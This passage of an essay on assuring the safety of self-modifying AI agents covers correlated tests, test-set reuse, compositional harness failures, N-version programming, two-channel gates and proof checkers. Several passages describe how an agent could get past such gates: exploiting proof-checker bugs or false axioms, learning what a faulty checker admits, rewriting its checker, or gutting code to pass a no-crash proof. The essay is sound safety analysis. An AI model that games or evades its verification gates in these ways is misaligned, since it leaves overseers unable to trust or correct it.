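Correlated tests can mislead even if every case comes from the right distribution. The n + 1 routine that forgets to carry fails on numbers that end in 9, and testing it on 2,186 random draws gave an error level of 10^-100. Suppose another tester draws only 219 numbers at random and adds nine others that end in the same digit as each one. This makes 2,190 tests, slightly more than before, but each group of ten passes or fails together. The error level is therefore 0.9^219, or about 10^-10, which is 10^90 times higher than with the independent draws.

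Correlations are usually weaker than this. Suppose n tests fall into groups of m, and two results in the same group have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. An average over all the tests is then only as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. If a developer tests an agent on 100 tasks, with 100 rewordings of each, the 10,000 tests are worth the following:

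| Correlation between rewordings of a task | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,025 |
| 0.1 | 917 |
| 0.5 | 198 |
| 1 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred rewordings of one task are worth about two independent tasks. (The formula applies to averages. The value of a record without failures also depends on how failures cluster.)

A weak correlation among all the tests can reduce the effective sample size more than a strong correlation within small groups. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because all the tests use the same simulator, the effective sample size can never exceed 100, even with a billion tests.

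*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a typical justification for treating software tests as independent: the software is rarely called on, and it and its surroundings effectively reset between calls. Engineers might argue this for a power station's emergency shutdown system, but it is much harder to argue for an agent that keeps notes and rewrites its own instructions, since each task can change how the agent handles the next.

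In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also from 2022, Salako and Zhao worked out what an assessor can still claim when they doubt that the tests are independent. In some scenarios, a system that had never failed deserved less confidence than one that had failed a few times, because a few scattered failures can be evidence that the tests were not all repeating the same easy case.

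### What tests need if the data are not i.i.d.

Steinhardt was right to tell Yudkowsky that not all statistical tests require i.i.d. data. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, has a version for dependent data, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. Instead of independence, it requires a bound on the expected value of each score given everything that happened before. If each score lies between 0 and 1 and this conditional mean is never below μ, the average of n scores falls short of μ by t or more with probability at most

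e^(−2nt²),

exactly as it would with i.i.d. data. The cases can come from different distributions, and the tester can choose each one after seeing the earlier results.

A similar version of the zero-failure bound uses each test's probability of failing, given the results of all earlier tests. The chance that these probabilities add up to 3 or more and the system still passes every test is at most 5%. If the system passes all n tests, the tester can therefore conclude, at an error level of 5%, that the probabilities averaged less than 3/n.

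But that conclusion covers only the tests already run. Daniels and Tudor's program with a counter had no chance of failing on its first 65,535 runs and was certain to fail on the next. A tester who concluded after the first 65,535 runs that its average failure probability had been very low would have been correct.

Extending the result to the next case requires knowing that the failure probability there, given the past, is no higher than the average so far. In Freivalds' check of a matrix product, the checker's random choices guarantee that every trial has at least a one-half chance of exposing a wrong answer, whatever happened in earlier trials. For a self-modifying system, the equivalent premise would be that the next modification is no more dangerous than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's objection about changes of context applies to that premise, and a better statistical test cannot remove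 the objection.

### Reusing the test set

Many self-improving agents test every candidate on the same set of cases. This violates even the weaker condition, because the agent has already used those cases to decide what to try next.

Suppose 1,000 programs guess the answers to the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each is right about half the time, but the best of them will probably score about 51.6%. If the developer picks that program and gives it fresh questions, its expected score will be 50%.

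The bias can be much larger if the developer builds new candidates out of earlier winners. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with a training set and a test set of 10,000 randomly generated cases each. Every case had 10,000 random numbers as its attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the attributes that correlated noticeably with the label, in the same direction, in both sets. Then they let the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set vote on the label. This classifier was right on more than 63% of the test set.

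By Hoeffding's inequality, a program that guesses has less than a 10^-146 chance of scoring that well on 10,000 fresh cases. A tester who forgot that the test set had been used to choose the attributes could therefore report evidence far stronger than the 10^-100 of the 2013 debate, for a claim that is completely false.

The same thing happens in practice, though less dramatically. In competitions run by the company Kaggle, participants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a fixed test set. At the end, Kaggle scores their best entries on data that nobody has used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that comparing the two scores often reveals significant overfitting to the reused set.

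*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a self-improvement loop. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. One of the rules tested adopted the highest-scoring change whenever it beat the current version on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, this rule adopted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

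Even so, the final programs had improved by 7 percentage points on average, and scores on the reused examples overstated this gain by only 0.4 points. A stricter rule split an error level of 5% among all 1,600 possible comparisons in a run, but made no correction for reuse. It accepted no false improvements, but it accepted far fewer modifications overall. So most of the 75 mistakes probably came from picking winners and testing many times, rather than from earlier scores shaping later candidates. Sun and colleagues note that reuse often does less damage in practice than worst-case theory predicts.

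It can still waste effort. In a question-answering run in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026), stopping after four rounds and keeping the first round's version gave comparable results on unseen questions.

#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to draw fresh data for every decision, but this can take far more data. If a developer lists a billion modifications in advance, about 130,000 shared cases are enough to estimate all their mean scores to within 0.01, with at most a 1% chance that any estimate is off by more than that. If each modification depends on earlier scores and needs its own 130,000 cases, the total is 130 trillion.

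A gate can also reveal less about the test set by telling the system only whether each candidate was accepted. After k decisions there are at most 2^k possible histories, and Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that reusing the test set then multiplies the error level by at most 2^k. For 1,000 decisions this factor is about 10^301, so each test needs an error level of about 10^-303 to keep the total at 1%. This is practical for an average, because estimating a mean score to within 0.01 at this level takes only about 3.5 million cases.

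Testing requires fewer cases if the gate rarely accepts anything, because there are fewer possible histories. For a billion candidates and at most 100 acceptances, about 10 million cases would be enough. Extremely small error levels are therefore useful because they can allow data to be reused, but they do not make the modifications less likely to fail.

Another method, Thresholdout, lets a developer see scores. It compares a candidate's score on the training set with its score on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. In the experiment with random data, it prevented the false result of 63%.

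Adding noise to every answer also helps. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that the amount of data needed then grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, rather than in direct proportion to it, as with exact averages. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can do much better in the worst case. Some recent gates for self-improving agents include their own corrections for reused data.

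### Modifications that are safe only separately

Two modifications that are each safe can be dangerous together. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in an agent's harness, which is the memory, prompts, skills and tools around its language model. In their introductory example, a rule lets an authorised group use the bank accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Bob can use that account only if the agent keeps both updates.

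The researchers produced updates with existing self-improvement methods, planted no attacks, and kept the language model, Qwen3-32B, fixed. For each request and each pair of updates to different parts of the harness, they tested the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. They counted a case as eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update alone was safe and left the agent able to do its task. They defined a failure as a safety violation that occurred only with both updates, and confirmed it by inspecting the agent's actions.

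They also tested sets of three updates, where they required the original agent, each single update and each pair to be safe. The results on three safety benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | too few to analyse |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

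In total, 43 pairs and 18 triples failed although all their parts had passed. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to estimate how common such failures are, and the percentages would be a poor estimate. The AgentDojo cases came from only ten different pairs of updates, all involving the same tool, and 60 variants of a request to calculate a refund. Results from such similar cases are likely to be correlated, so the 157 cases may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. But one genuine case is enough to show that testing updates separately can miss a danger.

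The union bound still works for a series of modifications, but each figure in the sum has to be the chance that a modification ruins a system already containing all the earlier ones. Testing each modification separately leaves out their combinations, which soon outnumber the modifications. A thousand modifications form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, there would be a 39% chance of at least one unsafe pair, even if every modification were safe on its own.

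A gate can test each candidate inside the current version, with all the earlier modifications in place, instead of testing every combination separately. But Zhang and colleagues point out that two updates can both be present in every test without ever affecting the same action. The gate would find the problem with Bob only if Bob asked to use that account in one of the test cases.

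## Can independent safeguards be multiplied to reach 10^-100?

Yudkowsky's method for getting tiny failure probabilities without sampling combines reliable transistors with a proof that one wrong instruction does no harm. It relies on multiplying probabilities. If a failure requires two independent errors, its probability is the product of theirs. Likewise, a hundred safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together with probability 10^-100 if they fail independently.

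### Tolerating hardware errors

Suppose a program executes 10^12 instructions per run, and each instruction independently goes wrong with probability 10^-18. The expected number of errors per run is then 10^-6. If any error is fatal, the program fails about once in a million runs.

Now suppose someone proves that the program survives any single wrong instruction, so that only two or more errors can make it fail. A trillion instructions form about 5 × 10^23 pairs, and both members of a given pair go wrong with probability 10^-36. The program therefore fails with a probability of about 5 × 10^-13. In general, if a run has λ expected errors, where λ is small, and the program tolerates up to k of them, it fails with a probability of about

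λ^(k+1) / (k+1)!

With λ at 10^-6, the program has to tolerate 14 errors to get its failure probability below 10^-100. A billion modifications require a failure probability of 10^-11 per modification, and tolerating one error is enough for that if the code runs only once per modification.

But there may also be events that corrupt many instructions at once, such as a power surge. The last column of this table adds a common-cause failure with a probability of 10^-12 per run:

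| Errors tolerated | Failure probability if errors are independent | With a common-cause failure added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^-13 | 1.5 × 10^-12 |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^-19 | 10^-12 |
| 14 | 7.6 × 10^-103 | 10^-12 |

Tolerating more than one or two errors makes almost no difference, because the surge makes the program fail anyway. The last version's failure probability is still 10^88 times higher than 10^-100.

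Butler and Finelli thought it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent in computers with separate cases and power supplies. Even then, engineers can overlook a shared cause of failure. An aircraft crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, as Knight and Leveson noted in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

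Extra copies also give no protection against a mistake in the program itself. If each computer has a hardware error in one run in a million, a majority vote among 37 of them will be wrong with probability below 10^-100. But if all 37 run the 32-bit n + 1 routine on the largest number, they will all return 0.

### Separately written programs

Engineers hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams each write a program from the same specification, a method called N-version programming. The system runs all the programs and uses the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli calculated that if three programs fail independently, each on one input in a million, the majority will be wrong on about 3 inputs in 10^12. At one input a second, the system would have about a 10^-8 chance of failing in an hour. Without assuming independence, they could say only that the chance was between zero and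 about 1%.

To test the assumption of independence, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a trusted reference program.

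Six programs never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion.

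The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

#### The criticisms

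Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, that the programs were too short and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis thought a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. In a study at UCLA, his own university, six teams had used six programming languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

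In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA researchers counted identical faults but did not report a test for independent failures. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. The students' programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA study that had published failure rates. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs developed by a method much like UCLA's and also found that the failures were not independent.

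Another criticism concerned the definition of failure. Mark Joseph, a former student, argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors. If their answers differ, the system can stop, as the Airbus A310's flap control does when its two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Joseph's definition makes more sense for a gate, because refusing a modification is usually safe. But a gate answers only yes or no, so if two checkers are both wrong about a harmful modification, they both approve it.

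Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, a single program failed on about 70 inputs in 100,000, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 4. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have failed on about 0.1 inputs in 100,000.

#### Why people who never met make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails only on a random tenth of those. Each program's failure rate is then one in a thousand. Multiplying those rates gives a joint failure on one input in a million, but the two programs actually fail together on one in 10,000, because a failure by one means the input is hard, and the other fails on a tenth of hard inputs.

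In a worse case, one input in a thousand is so hard that every program gets it wrong. Each program then has the same failure rate as before, but adding more programs doesn't help at all.

### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the anti-missile specification to five AI coding tools running 23 models, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

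Geometry was again the main cause. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Programs written by different models in different languages made this same mistake.

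Ron and colleagues nevertheless concluded that voting is useful. The average single program failed 387 times, and the average majority of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. These figures overstate the benefit of voting. One program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs falls to 173. Of the groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two faultless programs, so their majority was always correct. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs.

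A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve models on 224 contest-style programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When the same model had written all five programs, the vote brought only 24% of that improvement. Prompting the model differently made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Asking its own model for a second opinion on a modification should therefore give an agent much less protection than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests.

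The same problem affects other combinations of safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures overlap little with those of existing ones, even if it fails more often. For example, suppose a safeguard misses 1% of dangers. Adding a second that misses the same 1% doesn't help, but adding one that independently misses 20% reduces the share missed to 0.2%.

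### Can an experiment confirm independence?

These experiments don't rule out that some other set of programs fails independently. But Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could confirm that independence at the reliability levels that matter.

Suppose three programs each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. If they fail independently, a majority vote fails at a rate of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour. But suppose two of them fail together at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. A developer who tested the system for a hundred years would have about a 92% chance of never seeing a joint failure. The developer might then conclude that the programs were independent and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

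To avoid this mistake, the developer would have to test for joint failures as rare as the claimed failure rate. The zero-failure bound applies again, so a claim of 10^-100 would require about 3 × 10^100 tests without a joint failure. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programs did not fail independently, but no feasible experiment could confirm independence to a hundred decimal places.

Butler and Finelli left open the possibility that someone could find a formula for calculating the system's failure probability from quantities that need only moderate testing, and justify the formula by analysis rather than experiment.

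### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives such a formula for a special kind of system, although one of the formula's two quantities comes mainly from proof and analysis. Its example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that its engineers might have been able to make that claim about it.

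Let channel A be the complicated one, and let pA be the probability that it fails on a random demand. Testers can estimate this by sampling. Let channel B be the simple one, and let pB be the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. Littlewood and Rushby call B "possibly perfect". The argument runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
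2. If B has no faults, it never fails. So the system can fail only if B is faulty.
3. Assume the worst about a faulty B, that it fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is faulty.
4. Whether B is faulty doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If pA is known, learning that B is faulty therefore doesn't change the probability that A fails on the next random demand.
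5. The system's failure probability is therefore at most pA × pB.

Step 4 would be wrong if it used failure rates for both A and B, because a failure by B on a particular demand suggests that the demand is hard for A too. But a fault somewhere in B is not evidence of how hard the present demand is. If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has a 1% chance of being faulty, the system fails on a random demand with probability at most 10^-5, however unevenly difficulty is spread across demands.

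The argument holds only if the tests of A match real use, the testers recognise failures, and the two channels share very little machinery. B must also be free of dangerous faults in both its specification and its code, so proving that B meets a mistaken specification doesn't make it perfect. If anyone finds a fault in B during the final assessment, the claim of perfection fails and B has to be replaced.

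A self-modifying system could also break step 4. Suppose A is a statistical test of proposed modifications, B is a small, formally verified checker, and the gate rejects any modification that fails either check. If the system learns what a faulty B lets through and proposes more of it, B's fault changes the mix of modifications that reach A. A's failure rate on earlier proposals may not apply to the new ones.

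#### Doubts that the channels share

Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly, and one discovery can change both estimates. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what the plant needed, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that something common to both channels is wrong, and assume that the system then fails with certainty. The bound becomes approximately

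C + pA × pB.

In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier sent commands to the pumps, but a fault in that computer kept its commands from getting through. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. A mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy had disabled both the fuel control and its backup alarm.

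In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood applied the two-channel argument to computers that must finish each task by a deadline. They had to assume that the deadlines themselves were right. If a deadline were too late for stable flight, both channels could meet it and the aircraft would still be in danger.

Littlewood and Rushby thought 10^-5 a plausible and cautious value for C. With pA at 10^-3 and pB at 10^-2, the bound is about 2 × 10^-5. Testing can support values of pA down to about 10^-4, and Littlewood and Rushby considered values of pB between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible. At the lowest of these values, the product is 10^-8, but adding C brings the total to about 10^-5. To reach 10^-100 with pA at 10^-4, an assessor would have to put the chance of a fault in B below 10^-96 and the chance of a shared mistake below 10^-100.

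Another method, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, doesn't require a value for C. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that pB is below 10^-4 can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10^-8. The separate doubts of 5% and 10% add up to as much as 15% doubt about the combined claim, and if that claim is wrong, the system could fail much more often.

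#### Over many uses

A low probability of having any faults has an advantage over a low failure rate when a system has to work for a very long time. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, imagined a critical component in a million cars that make a total of 3 billion trips. With a failure rate of 10^-9 per trip, the component has only about a 5% chance of never failing. But if there is a 90% chance that it has no faults, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however many trips the cars make.

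They thought such confidence was plausible only for very simple programs that engineers had checked with great effort, or for particular kinds of failure that a formal proof had ruled out. They still wanted realistic tests, because a faulty program may be very likely to fail. For example, the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and a single realistic test could have revealed it.

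The same reasoning applies to a gate with two channels. Suppose A accepts one harmful modification in a thousand and B has a 1% chance of being faulty. If A and B don't share mistakes, the gate accepts a single harmful modification with probability at most 10^-5. After about a thousand harmful proposals, A has probably accepted at least one, and the protection depends mostly on B. Even after a billion, the chance that the gate has ever accepted a harmful modification is at most 1%, because B must be faulty for that to happen. This limit holds only while B stays the same. If the system can rewrite B, each new version may introduce a new fault.

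## What does a proof about code guarantee, and can it cover later versions?

In the two-channel gate, the total risk could stay below 1% over a billion modifications because one channel probably had no faults. Testing can show that a program has no faults only if it covers every input, but a proof can show this as long as its assumptions are true.

### One proof for every input

A routine can multiply two whole numbers, a and b, by repeated addition. It sets a total and a counter to 0. While the counter is less than a, it adds b to the total and 1 to the counter. Then it returns the total. The machine again stores whole numbers up to 4,294,967,295.

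The proof starts from a *precondition*, which must be true before the routine runs. Here it is that a × b is at most 4,294,967,295. The *postcondition*, which must be true at the end, is that the total equals a × b. A *loop invariant* connects the two. It is a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop, in this case that the total equals the counter times b and the counter is at most a. The argument runs as follows:

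1. At the start, the counter and the total are both 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and the counter is less than a. Adding b to the total and 1 to the counter keeps the total equal to the counter times b, and the counter is still at most a. The total is therefore at most a × b, so by the precondition it fits in the machine.
3. When the loop stops, the counter is not less than a. By the invariant it is also not more than a, so it equals a, and the total is a × b.
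4. The counter rises by 1 on each pass, so the loop does stop.

These four steps cover all of the roughly 100 billion pairs of numbers that satisfy the precondition. On a 64-bit machine, there would be about 9 × 10^20 such pairs, and the proof would not be any longer.

The proof covers only inputs that meet the precondition. If a and b are both 65,536, their product is one more than the largest number the machine can store, and the routine returns 0. A proof about code that calls this routine must show that the code never passes it numbers whose product is too large to store.

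For real programs, people write proofs in a formal language and run them through a proof checker such as Rocq or Lean. The checker's core, called the kernel, compares each step with a fixed set of rules. The kernel should reject any invalid step, no matter who found the proof or how.

### What a billion proofs have in common

Proofs that rely on the same axioms and checker share one risk of error, which does not grow with each new version. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms or the checker are wrong, the chance that at least one accepted version violates a fixed specification is at most 1%, whether there are ten versions or a billion.

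However, a single false axiom can make all the proofs unreliable. Suppose the axioms correctly describe the 32-bit machine, including its return to 0 after the largest number, 4,294,967,295, but also include the rule that n + 1 is always greater than n. They imply that 0 is greater than 4,294,967,295, which contradicts the correct axioms. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so the system could find a formally valid proof that any modification is safe.

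Human mathematicians might work for years without finding such a contradiction. A system that benefits from getting its modifications accepted is more likely to find it, because when it searches for proofs it is also searching for flaws in the gate.

The proofs also have to share a specification. If every modification needs a new specification, each one may contain a new mistake, and the chances of these mistakes add up as the chances of failure do in a series of tests.

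### Where verified programs have failed

A compiler translates a program's code into instructions for a processor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a compiler for the language C, among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's developers proved that the instructions it produces behave as the original program should.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues at the University of Utah reported on three years of testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code from at least one valid program.

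CompCert's wrong code came from an unverified part that processed the source text before the proved part began. Yang and colleagues also found that CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof did not rule this out because its model of the processor put no limit on the number's size. The assembler, a separate program, caught the mistake.

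The same study is strong evidence in favour of proofs. Its tests found bugs in every other compiler's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's. After CompCert's developers fixed the early problems, testing that used about six years of processor time found no further wrong code.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar pattern in 2017, when they examined three verified distributed systems, which coordinate several computers over a network. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One system could lose data if it crashed while saving a snapshot, and one tool could report success when the theorem prover had crashed. They found no bugs in the communication protocols that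 the developers had proved correct.

A gate for self-modification would need similar connecting code to pass the modification to the checker, read the result and install exactly the version the checker approved. A fault in any of these steps could let through a modification that nobody has proved safe, even if every proof is valid.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

For a long time, the main objection to proofs was the effort they required. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating system core that keeps other programs apart). Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pre-QED* that it took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, so verification averaged fewer than 450 lines per person-year.

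Language models have greatly reduced the work such proofs require. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

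Nobody had to write a specification by hand. Many open-source projects already have fuzz tests, short programs that feed random bytes to a library and watch for crashes. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned 239 of these into theorems:

1. The researchers compiled each fuzz test and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. They added checks that turn invalid uses of memory into crashes.
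2. Software combined this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the theorem that the program exits normally on every input below 64 megabytes.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. A dishonest way to pass would be to rewrite the program so that it does nothing and can't crash. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches and kept a record of them for auditing.

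The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Within their model, the proofs show that none of these inputs causes a crash, which no sampling method could show.

The model covers programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic published specifications for some targets but could not prove them. The no-crash theorem is also much weaker than the one for seL4, whose developers proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. A program that returns a wrong answer without crashing satisfies the no-crash theorem, unless the fuzz test checks the answer. Some fuzz tests do, for example by compressing a file and testing whether decompression restores it.

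*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes proofs of much richer properties. Their team at Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify code from Signal, the encrypted messaging system, as it runs on ARM processors. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read old messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

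The project took four weeks, according to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

### Proving the wrong thing

A fuzz test usually calls a library in one fixed way, and the resulting theorem covers only that way. Lim and colleagues show the danger with a small example library that reads data in pieces. A program opens a stream and can request bytes from it more than once. If a request is too large, the library should reduce it to the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly reduces it only to the total length of the stream.

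The fuzz test opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. On a first read, the bytes remaining and the total length are the same, so the mistake has no effect and the no-crash theorem is true. But if a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the library copies bytes 41 to 80, and the last 16 come from memory outside the stream. Attackers have used mistakes of this kind to steal passwords and keys.

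A proof for every possible sequence of reads would need a loop invariant that the current position is never beyond the end of the stream. The faulty code breaks this invariant on the second read, when the position reaches 80, so anyone who tried to prove the stronger theorem would discover the bug.

Lim and colleagues found that the fuzz tests for 29 of the libraries in the Anthropic project called, on average, only 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5%. The researchers used AI agents to write broader tests, which include 89.3% of the functions on average and call them in any order the library's documentation allows. Running these as ordinary random tests revealed new bugs.

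They have not proved the no-crash theorem for the broader tests, and they challenge others to do so. They left out two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each provides more than 2,000 functions and a test covering them would be too long for people to review properly.

So the difficulty has moved from proofs to specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The proof is in the spec*, although they work for a company that sells verification and so have a commercial interest in the remaining difficulties. They write that having an AI formalise a program is a very effective way to find bugs but doesn't yet show that the program is correct.

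Trying to verify programs known to be faulty can expose a weak specification. Chaudhuri and colleagues tried their method on old versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, and it correctly failed to verify them. If the specification had been too weak to exclude those vulnerabilities, the proofs might have succeeded. But this check is a form of testing, and it covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of.

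#### Bugs in the checker

Proof checkers are programs and have bugs too. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that users of Coq, as Rocq was then called, had found about one critical bug in it per year. A critical bug is one that could let the checker accept a proof of something false.

These bugs did little harm while people wrote the proofs, because a person who stumbled on a proof that 0 equals 1 would report it. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider that a language model may have exploited a bug in the kernel. Many of them also validate such proofs with a tool called comparator.

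Checking a proof with several independently written kernels should also help. But the experiments on N-version programming suggest that the kernels will share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent, especially where the rules of the logic are complicated.

### Why a system can't trust all its own proofs

A system that checks its modifications by proof may eventually want to modify the part that does the checking. Here it runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem is:

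If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent T of this kind can prove that it is consistent, that is, free of contradictions:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the result T*.
3. T* can then prove that T doesn't prove P, since otherwise P would be true.
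4. If T* contained a contradiction, then assuming that P is false would lead to a contradiction in T, and this would be a proof of P in T. Step 3 rules out such a proof, so T* can prove that T* is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, T* must therefore be inconsistent. As step 4 explained, this means that T proves P.

If a system's theory T is consistent, it cannot contain the general principle that whatever T proves is true. If T contained this principle for every statement, it would contain it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem T would prove that 0 = 1.

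Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in their 2013 draft on tiling agents, showed what this means for an agent that builds a successor. Suppose the agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering a faster version of itself that follows the same rule:

1. By reading the new version's code, the agent can prove that the new version will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
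2. To approve the new version, the agent has to prove that its actions will actually be safe.
3. It therefore needs the principle "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action that the new version might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can supply this for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe.

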